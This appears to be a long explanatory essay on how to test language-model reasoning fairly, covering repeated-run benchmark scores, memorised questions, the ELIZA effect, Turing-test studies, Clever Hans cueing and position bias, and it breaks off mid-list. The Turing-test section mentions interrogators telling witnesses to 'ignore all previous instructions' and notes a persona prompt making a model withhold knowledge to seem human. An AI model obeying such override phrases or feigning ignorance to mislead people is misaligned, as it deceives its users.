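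The final set has 544 questions in 136 families of four, which differ in details such as names, order or layout but need the same skill. Each model answered every question six times without tools. If it was right in c of the six runs, the chance that four runs picked at random were all right is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. One slip in six already lowers this to 5 ÷ 15, or a third. Multiplying the figures for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 right answers out of 16, which is the benchmark's main score. The table compares it with more lenient scores for six of the 18 models.

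| | One try | All 4 tries at a question | All 16 tries at a family | At least 1 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 98.8% |

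An enthusiast could quote the last column and a debunker the one before it, though both columns describe the same answers. Even the best model makes enough mistakes for people to screenshot. If 100 people each asked GPT-6.2 Astra a question picked at random from this set, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one of them got a wrong answer.

Repeating a question helps more with some models than with others. Astra answers a question correctly 16 times in a row in 92.4% of cases, compared with the 70% expected if its mistakes were spread evenly over all its answers, because it repeatedly fails the same few questions. Its score barely rises, from 97.8% to 97.9%, when it needs only one success in four tries. Flash-Lite's score rises from 68.7% to 83.6%, so many of its failures disappear on later attempts.

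A failure on one question is also weak evidence that a model lacks the skill being tested. A model without the skill should tend to fail the whole family of questions. But among the 12 best models, most families with any mistakes had them in only one of the four questions. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three versions produced 11 wrong answers in total. A tester who happened to pick the hard version would have judged nearly every model incapable of the task, although almost all of them could do it.

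Kelly and colleagues had a language model classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to misperceiving a picture, which has little to do with inference. Astra got all 16 tries right for 98.3% of the mathematical and symbolic families. Settings also matter. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on those families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

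These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the team kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The comparison with people also calls for caution. Four people tried the first question in each family, and 90.8% of their answers were right, even after the team had discarded questions that fewer than three of the four could answer. Nobody asked them 16 times, but if they made mistakes at random at that rate, they would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. Their mistakes probably cluster, so the true figure may well be higher.

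### Questions the model has seen before

A model has had prior exposure to a test question if the question, or one much like it, was in its training data or is somewhere the model can look it up. A question that goes viral soon enters the text that developers use to train new models, and a chatbot with web access can find it within hours. The model may then pass by recalling the answer, which is why the "strawberry" and car wash questions now reveal little about new models.

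Kelly and colleagues guard against prior exposure by keeping 432 of their 544 questions private. Ku used an LSAT from April 2025, after every model's training data ended, and compared the models' scores on it with their scores on ten other tests. If exposure had inflated the scores on those ten, the models should have done worse on the new one. GPT-5 scored 98.7% on the new test and 98.8% on the others, and three of the other four leading models did slightly better on the new one. The new test had only 77 questions, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The models had presumably also trained on many LSAT questions of the same kinds, as human applicants do.

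When a question is already public, a tester can alter it and check whether the model still answers correctly. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, varies details such as names and numbers in the school maths problems of GSM8K. A model that had memorised the original answers should do worse on the new versions.

A drop in accuracy has other possible causes. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and rewording alone can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often fail the original wording of a benchmark question and then answer a paraphrase correctly, which memorising the original can't explain. It concludes that some apparent signs of exposure may partly reflect sensitivity to wording.

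Humanity's First Exam gives a rough idea of how much accuracy varies between versions of a question without prior exposure, because its authors wrote all the questions themselves. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four tries right on 95.6% of the first questions in each family and 93.2% of the variants. Among the 12 best models, the gap was never more than 4.5 points. If accuracy falls by two or three points when a famous question is altered, that isn't much evidence of memorisation, but a fall of 40 points would be hard to explain by wording alone.

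### Altered riddles

Exposure can also make a model fail. In a famous puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time, without leaving the goat alone with the wolf or the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. If a tester changes the puzzle so that the boat has room for all three, one crossing is enough, but a model may still give the seven-crossing solution.

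Current models still make this kind of mistake. In 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of responding to the detail that had changed. These were less than 1% of all answers. Most of the questions weren't riddles, so this figure doesn't measure how often models miss the change in an altered riddle.

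Reciting the seven crossings is good evidence that the model relied on the famous solution in that answer, but weaker evidence that it can't solve the altered puzzle, because recalling the famous answer may have kept it from working out the new one. To separate these explanations, the tester can write a third version with the same logic and an unfamiliar story, such as a courier with three parcels and a van that holds them all. A model that solves the courier version but not the farmer version can do the reasoning and fails to detect when it is needed, while a model that fails both has a more basic problem.

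A pass needs the same scrutiny as a failure. Altered riddles are popular tests, so a model may have seen the best-known alterations and learned to expect a twist. It might then say that a farmer can take all his animals across a river in one trip, even when the boat has room for only one of them. The tester should therefore also ask the original riddle, and count a wrong answer to it as a false alarm.

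People also make these mistakes. One question that Kelly and colleagues tried out was about a treaty for an event that never happened, and three of the four people who answered named a real treaty.

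## How testers read the answers: the ELIZA effect and its opposite

Even when a test uses a fair question and many repeated runs, someone has to interpret the answers. Readers can overestimate a program because it writes like a person, or underestimate it because its mistakes are unlike a person's.

### How ELIZA worked

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first chatbot, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1966. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, it was the first language program designed specifically to interact with people. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how it worked. Suppose a user typed "It seems that you hate me":

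1. The program looked for words from a small dictionary of keywords and found "you".
2. It tried the patterns stored with that keyword until one fitted. Here the pattern was any words, "you", any words, "me", which cut the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. It applied a rule attached to the pattern, which put "What makes you think I" before the third piece and "you" after it.
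4. It printed "What makes you think I hate you".

The rule would work just as well with a made-up verb in place of "hate". If the program found no keyword, it printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had said earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user says that a boyfriend made them come, later mentions a frightened father, and then types only "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. The program went back to the boyfriend because it had no rule for "Bullies", although the question reads like a therapist's insight.

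ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, so much of its apparent intelligence came from them.

In 1966, Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. His *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) added a story about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) recounts that by 1976 he saw users' readiness to credit ELIZA with understanding as "powerful delusional thinking".

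The secretary's request is weak evidence that she was deluded, since people also want privacy when they write a diary. Weizenbaum had told users to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and the replies quickly got worse when users stopped pretending. The 2026 paper warns that people who call a chatbot conscious may not believe it, and the same is presumably true of people who say a chatbot understands them.

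### What the name assumes

Douglas Hofstadter, who later put nonsense questions to GPT-3, discussed the "Eliza effect" in a 1995 book chapter. The course notes *Reading Assignment* quote his definition of it as people's tendency "to read far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer has strung together. A trivial case would be someone who thinks a cash machine is grateful because its screen displays "thank you". Hofstadter was more worried about professionals, some of whom had credited a program with making an analogy between heat flow and water flow. The program had only matched two data structures and had no knowledge that water is wet.

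Hofstadter's definition of the ELIZA effect includes the word "warranted", so nobody can call a reaction to ChatGPT an ELIZA effect in his sense without first showing that the understanding is missing. The label therefore can't be evidence that it is missing. This was easy to show for ELIZA because Weizenbaum printed the rules in an appendix, and the rules don't depend on what most of the words mean. Nobody can determine a modern model's abilities by reading a list of rules. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that ChatGPT seems designed to encourage the ELIZA effect, but accepts that it is not a simple system like ELIZA.

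Weizenbaum thought the crucial test of understanding was whether someone could draw valid conclusions from what they were told, and that keeping a conversation going proved little. ELIZA would have failed this test because it discarded nearly everything the user typed. Today's models often pass. For example, they may change their advice when a couch in the question is replaced with a lamp. The comparison with ELIZA is therefore about the reader. Someone who infers understanding from either program's sympathetic tone is reasoning badly, even if one of the programs does understand.

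Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe attributing human traits to technology as an automatic response that even technical experts have. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that how someone introduces a model affects the mental capacities people attribute to it, so a tester's verdict may depend partly on what they have heard about the model before it answers anything.

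### Interrogators in the Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. They analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. Some models received little more than an instruction to pass as human. Others were also given the persona of a 19-year-old who likes video games, seldom writes more than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. The table shows how often interrogators chose the program as the human.

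| | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators more often than the real people did. Without it, the same model won half as often, although its ability to reason presumably hadn't changed. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, which would make no sense if winning depended mainly on reasoning. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. They deny that simple tricks alone can explain GPT-4.5's success, because it had to seem more human than a real person. Their argument is reasonable, since ELIZA lost three quarters of its games, but holding a natural conversation for five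 minutes is very different from solving problems.

Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61% and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). One interrogator was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was the human because it "had human vibes", while the actual human had "human imitation vibes".

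The most accurate interrogators said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a standard trick such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions. Those who asked about the weather or human experiences were the least accurate. This doesn't prove that strange questions help, because the interrogators chose their own questions and the better interrogators may have preferred strange ones. Knowing a lot about language models or frequently using chatbots made no consistent difference to accuracy.

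Expectations about machines also misled people. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the reasons that most often accompanied a correct verdict. If ignorance is now a sign of being human, a model can improve its chances of passing by withholding knowledge, as the persona prompt instructed.

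A newer experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), tried the test in Finland, where the researchers expected a model to have more trouble passing. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, so the model met the criterion the researchers had registered in advance. However, 17 right out of 33 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 35% to 67%, so 36 games aren't enough to show that the judges were only guessing.

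### Generalising from one answer

People who have seen a model answer one question usually want to know how it will do on others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people infer this from one answer, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question and could then revise the estimate.

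For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A program trained on the participants' responses estimated the average chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that a right answer to an easy question about colour would hardly affect what people expected on a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer would be more likely to affect it.

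It is sensible to judge people by their failures on easy questions, because someone who can't do the easy question probably can't do the hard one. Judging models the same way helps explain why a screenshot of one absurd failure is so persuasive. But models often fail one version of a question and pass others that need the same skill, as most of the leading models did in Humanity's First Exam.

A correct answer can mislead people in the same way. In one of the questions, players swap positions in a football match. People who saw a model correctly give Claire's final position became more confident that it could also give Alice's. But Llama-2-70B got Claire's position right and Alice's wrong.

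To compare models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is how likely people think a correct answer is, and α is how much a mistake matters. Setting α to 1 represents a user who relies on the model whenever b is at least 50%, and setting it to 99 represents one who relies on it only when b is at least 99%. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models for the first user (0.569) and lowest for the second (0.379).

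Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The evidence is thin, because the eight scores for the cautious user ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. Part of the pattern would also appear with any better model, because the more questions a model gets right, the more people will trust it on the ones it gets wrong.

### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 participants read answers with explanations from three older models and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants gave the right one the higher estimate 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the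 right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the answers the same but varied the explanations. Some were long, others were short, and others only stated how sure the model was. Participants trusted the answers more when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at spotting the right ones (54% with long explanations and 57% with none). Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers looked only at cases where the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, participants could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily.

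Most participants were not experts in the subjects, and the researchers had chosen questions on which the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Some of the overconfidence may have come from a reasonable belief that chatbots usually do better. But this can't explain the effect of length, because the answers themselves hadn't changed.

A model's explanations also do little to help people predict what it will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance.

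### Clever Hans

Readers can also influence the answers they judge. In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans seemed able to read, count and do sums, answering by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner didn't, so that nobody could blame Hans's failures on tiredness or unfamiliar surroundings.

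| Task | Right when the questioner knew | Right when the questioner didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Pointing out a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

To test Hans on sums, his owner, Mr von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so nobody knew the total. Pfungst then put large blinders on Hans. The horse got 89% of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't.

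Pfungst eventually found the cue. After asking a question, people leaned forward a little, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. They did this without meaning to, and other spectators never noticed. Once Pfungst knew the signal, he could make Hans give any answer.

Von Osten had done experiments too. He believed that Hans could hear questions von Osten only thought, so he tried blocking the sound. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when von Osten thought the sound was blocked and all 28 right when von Osten thought it wasn't. Pfungst repeated these tests and found that Hans was sometimes right when he supposedly couldn't hear, and that he didn't need a question. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion, meaning that von Osten's own expectations had produced them.

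Scoring mattered as well. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, Hans was right in 24% of the 25 trials in which he clearly couldn't see the questioner, and in 72% of the 39 in which nobody could be sure. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which Hans couldn't see. That raised the success rate "without seeing" to 53%, which would suggest that the horse didn't need to see anyone.

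### Cueing a chatbot

A chatbot can't see the tester's head move, but a follow-up question can give the answer away. For example, when Heejin Jo asked how the car would get washed, the question pointed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the fact it was supposed to notice.

Even a neutral phrase such as "think again" is a cue if the tester uses it only after certain answers. Suppose a model answers a two-option question correctly 60% of the time and, when told to think again, switches its answer 40% of the time, whether or not it was right.

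| When the tester says "think again" | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Never | 60% |
| Only after wrong answers | 76% |
| Only after right answers | 36% |
| After every answer | 52% |

An enthusiast who asks the model to think again only when it is wrong will report 76%, and a debunker who asks only when it is right will report 36%. Both may feel they are being fair. To find out whether thinking again helps, the tester has to ask for it after every answer, right or wrong.

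Testers also choose which transcript to publish. If this model answers the question five times, there is a 99% chance of at least one right answer and a 92% chance of at least one wrong one, so the tester can nearly always find an answer that supports either view. Testers can end a long conversation when the model says what they hoped to hear. Hans's supporters also published selectively or vaguely. A school-board member named Grabow reported many successes in which the questioner supposedly hadn't known the answer, but he described the conditions so poorly that Pfungst couldn't analyse them.

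Cues are much easier to find in a complete transcript than they were with Clever Hans, because every hint is in writing. The transcript doesn't include attempts that the tester left out, so the tester should report how many there were. If nobody knows the answer to a question, as with Donald Knuth's open problem, the tester at least can't give away the solution.

### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers who try not to overrate models often end up underrating them. A student who cheats can pass an exam without knowing the subject, and a nervous student can fail despite knowing it. Psychologists consider both possibilities when they test people, but according to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who test models almost always consider only the first. They use the term "anthropocentric bias" for judging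 models by human standards without good reason, and describe two forms of it.

Auxiliary oversight means treating every failure as proof that an ability is missing when something else may have caused it. For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better, or by checking whether it gives "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied". Hu and Frank found that models often do better on the second kind of test, because it doesn't require them to make explicit judgements about grammar.

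Unequal test conditions can also make models look less capable than they are. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

This argument could be used to excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf limit it to extra demands that lower performance and are separate from the ability being tested. Having to identify the letters in "strawberry" meets both conditions if the tester wants to measure reasoning. Having to notice that the car must be brought to the car wash fails the second, because that is what the question tests.

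Other cases are harder to settle. Models can solve puzzles that ask how one string of letters relates to another, but Lewis and Mitchell found that they do worse when the alphabet is scrambled, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues reply that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without tools. People have to keep track of positions too, so the two sides disagree about whether tracking them is part of the analogy.

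The other form is mechanistic chauvinism, dismissing a success because the model's method differs from a person's. A model with a strange method of adding can still add if the method works for any numbers, whereas one that had only memorised a huge table of sums couldn't, since it would fail on new ones. Millière and Rathkopf agree that human thinking is the place to start, since it is arguably the only undisputed example we have to compare models with, but they don't agree that a model must match it.

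### Changing the standard after a pass

Weizenbaum described a related temptation in 1966: once someone explains how a program works, an observer thinks "I could have written that" and stops calling it intelligent. Weizenbaum hoped readers would do this with ELIZA, and they should have, because its rules ignored most of what people said. But being easy to explain is not enough to show that a program isn't intelligent. If it were, people would no longer count as intelligent once scientists had explained how the brain works.

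A tester may have good reason to change the standard after a model passes, for instance on discovering that the model had seen the question before. One way to check whether the change is fair is to ask if the tester would apply the new standard to people. The blogger who discounted car wash passes made in thinking mode presumably wouldn't discount a person's correct answer because the person had stopped to think.

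### Two readings of one transcript

Readers could make either error with Claude Sonnet 4.6's reply to Jo, which opened with "Short answer: Walk" and ended by recommending driving. An enthusiast could say that the model caught its own mistake, as a person might when thinking aloud. But Jo's template had told it to state the task, so a sentence about getting the car there doesn't prove much. A debunker could publish only the first line, or argue that nobody who understood the question would contradict themselves within a few sentences. But a person typing would have deleted "Walk" before sending, and a model can't delete what it has already written. To decide between these readings, we would need to know how often the model recovers after starting with "Walk", and whether it also ends up recommending driving when the user only wants to buy a gift card.

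## How a controlled experiment would test the same claims

Melanie Mitchell, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and proposes testing it with methods borrowed from research on babies and animals. Infants and animals can't describe what they know, so the psychologists who study them often have to choose between rival explanations of the same behaviour. Language models can describe what they know, but those descriptions aren't reliable, so researchers who study them face a similar problem.

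### The bouncing circle

Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, illustrates these methods with a long dispute about infants. In 2007 a team led by J. K. Hamlin had infants as young as six months watch a wooden circle with googly eyes fail to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed the circle to the top, and in another a square pushed it back down. When allowed to reach for either shape, the infants nearly always chose the helpful triangle. Control experiments suggested that they weren't just drawn to upward movement. The team concluded that infants prefer those who help others.

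In 2012 another team, led by D. Scarf, noticed that the circle bounced a little when it reached the top of the hill, but not in the scene with the square. Scarf's team moved the bounce around and found that infants tended to choose whichever shape had appeared in the scene with the bounce. When the circle bounced in both scenes, they chose each shape half the time. Hamlin replied in 2015 that small differences in the new scenes might have kept the infants from seeing that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

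Hamlin's team had been careful, but a control rules out only the explanation it was designed for, and nobody on the team had thought of the bounce. Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth. She recommends that testers watch for their tendency to see human traits in machines, design controls for other explanations, vary the questions, ask how the model gets its answers, distinguish what a model can do from what it does on a given test, and study its mistakes.

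### Competence and performance

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, an English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Babies drop their favourite toys as if they don't expect them to fall. Psychologists suspected that poor hand control might be the cause, so they used a test that didn't involve hands. They showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating object, apparently because they expected unsupported things to fall.

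Such an excuse can also be wrong. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since he failed even without having to speak, Firestone considers it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

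A defender who says that a model failed only because of the wording or the format can test that claim too, by removing the obstacle. If the model then succeeds, the defender was right, and if it still fails, the case against it is stronger.

### Task demands

Psychologists call an obstacle of this kind a task demand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, describe it as a feature that makes a task harder in ways unrelated to the ability the task is meant to measure. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems makes the test depend on reading as well, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

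Hu and Frank tested 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on four kinds of task. Each task had a more demanding and a less demanding form. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the more demanding form, the model had to write the price of the coat. In the less demanding form, the researchers checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the right answer, $1.50, than to the tempting wrong answer, $3.

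The models generally did better with the less demanding form, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant for number patterns, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage, but not for problems like the chair and coat, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. Hu and Frank also used number patterns and word prediction to test one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. Its abilities showed earlier with the less demanding form.

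None of these models had been post-trained, and all are weak by current standards, so we may learn little about today's chatbots from the size of the gap. But part of the difference between a small and a large model on an informal test could come from how well each handles the format. Whether that demand is "extra" depends on what the tester wants to know, as with the letters in "strawberry".

Millière and Rathkopf describe two other things that can hide an ability. One is too little computation. Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before answering, had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The other is interference from memorised answers. Researchers trained small networks on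 a type of addition and found that a network could learn a general method but still make mistakes, because sums it had memorised earlier interfered.

### A fair comparison with people

Psychologists try to give different species a fair chance at the same task. Lampinen's experiment did the same for people and language models, using nested sentences such as "The keys that the man beside the cabinets is holding are rusty", where "are" has to agree with the distant "keys". In the original comparison, only the people had received training. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples to make up for this, the human advantage disappeared. According to Millière and Rathkopf, this held even for sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

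If the examples taught the models something new, the training may have taught the people something too, and the original comparison was no fairer. Any difference in conditions needs a justification, and Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, applies this rule in both directions. If people need instructions to do well, the model should get them, but if people do well without practice, a model that needs worked examples hasn't matched them.

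A tester can sometimes make the comparison fairer by giving people the same restrictions as the model. Zhou and Firestone did this with images that had seemed to show that image-recognition programs see nothing as we do. The programs had labeled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. A model that may answer only "walk" or "drive" is similarly restricted.

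Identical conditions aren't always fair either. Psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money, because a rat has no use for money. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that a program, unlike a person, can repeat a task many times without tiring.

Testers who skip the human baseline assume that people would give the answers marked as correct. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, checked this for nine benchmarks by giving 30 questions from each to a total of 117 people. On average, the people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On one set of questions, about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The official answer for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was unsupportive,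 but people rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

Ying and colleagues deliberately chose mostly subjective topics, such as irony and morals, and collected only about ten judgements per question. People would surely agree more about whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9. But many informal tests also depend on judgement, for example about whether a question is nonsense, and the people who write them rarely check whether others agree.

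### What each requirement rules out

In an April Twitter thread, Frank (2023), who also worked on the study of task demands, compared informal tests of models to stopping a stranger in the street, asking them one computer science question and announcing what "people" can or can't compute. He called for several prompts, a control condition, evidence that the task measures the ability it is meant to measure, and at least dozens of questions and dozens of answers. His list, Ivanova's 14 pieces of advice and Mitchell's six habits overlap a good deal. Together with standard practice in psychology, the three lists suggest ten requirements, each of which rules out a rival explanation.

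| Requirement | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| A stated construct and a prediction that could fail | The tester would have counted any answer as support |
| Control items | The model responds this way whether or not the tested feature is there |
| Many new items | One question was unusual, or the model had seen it before |
| Varied wording | One phrasing happened to help or hurt |
| Repeated runs | The model was lucky or unlucky on a single try |
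| Counterbalanced order | The model favours whichever option comes first, or a certain letter |
| Blind scoring | The scorer saw what they expected to see |
| A matched human baseline | People would give the same answers, or had easier conditions |
| Related tasks | The model has a trick that works only on this kind of question |
| Analysis fixed in advance | The tester chose the score that gave the desired result |

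These requirements are demanding but not unrealistic. CORE-100, the set of matched scenarios about hidden constraints, meets most of them.

Ivanova suggests deleting the question and leaving only the answer options, a control that takes almost no effort. If the model still picks the same option, the question probably wasn't the reason for its choice. She also warns that replacing one word in a famous question, such as "trophy" with "prize", doesn't make it new, because a model can easily connect the two words.

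Repeated runs can't replace new questions. If a tester gives a model k runs on each of m questions, and the correlation between runs on the same question is r, the runs are worth about as much as this number of separate questions:

effective number = m × k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a model answers 10 questions 8 times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 80 answers give about as much information as single answers to 18 separate questions. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, they give only as much information as 10 answers.

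Fixing the analysis in advance matters because there are usually several defensible ways to score the answers. Suppose a model lacks the ability being tested and the tester tries five independent scoring rules, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one result looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Real scoring rules overlap, so the actual risk would be somewhat lower.

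### When counterbalancing hides a bias

Counterbalancing presents the options in one order half the time and in the reverse order the other half. It is the usual remedy for a model that favours a position, but it can hide the problem. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, call a model position-locked when it gives the same answer letter regardless of what the options contain. They compare it to a student who marks the first option on every question without reading it.

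Suppose a question offers honesty and loyalty as options A and B, then swaps them. The usual summary is

share choosing honesty = ½ × (share when honesty is A) + ½ × (share when honesty is B)

A model that always answers B gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 50%. An undecided model also gets ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 50%.

Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, with 20 runs in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 runs, across both orders, so the standard method would have shown a perfectly balanced view. The table shows the share of dilemmas on which three models gave the same majority letter in both orders, and how the results changed when the researchers accessed the models in other ways.

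| | Original client program | Direct access | Direct access with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | – | 22% |

An undecided model would give the same majority letter in both orders about 34% of the time by chance, so Sonnet's 50% isn't clear evidence of a lock, but the other two figures in the first column are. The lock also depended on how the researchers accessed the model, so two testers using different programs could reach opposite conclusions. Won and colleagues claim only that an answer determined by its letter isn't evidence of a model's values. They don't claim that the models' answers with reasoning on are their true views.

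The dilemmas had no right answers, but the same thing can happen in a test of reasoning, where a locked model would score 50% and appear to be guessing. A tester can detect the lock by scoring each order separately.

### Rebuilding the contract test

Suppose a consultancy plants an error in a contract, a chatbot catches it, and the consultancy announces that the chatbot understands contracts. The demonstration is one answer about one altered contract, with no unaltered version for comparison.

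The consultancy first has to say what it means by understanding contracts. A reasonable and testable meaning is that the model can work out what several clauses require when they are taken together. Two predictions follow, and either could fail:

- The model will object to a clause more often when it conflicts with other clauses than when it doesn't.
- It will correctly answer practical questions that depend on the same clauses, even when nobody mentions errors.

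The errors should not stand out. Suppose a contract requires a supplier to deliver software on 1 March, gives the customer 30 days to test it, and lets the customer withhold the last instalment if it fails. The last instalment is due on 15 April in the clean version and 15 March in the altered one. The altered date makes the right to withhold worthless, because the customer must pay halfway through the tests. Both dates look normal on their own, and a model has to combine three clauses to find the conflict. If the original contract said 10 April, both versions contain an edit, so a model can't identify the error from signs of editing.

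The experiment could run as follows:

1. The consultancy collects 80 unpublished contracts, removes the names and makes both versions of each. Two lawyers who didn't write the edits read the versions unlabelled and confirm that only one contains a conflict. The team replaces any contract on which they disagree.
2. It writes down the scoring rule and the analysis before running anything.
3. It submits each version three times, in a new conversation each time, with three differently worded requests. None of them hints at an error. One might ask what, if anything, the customer should change before signing.
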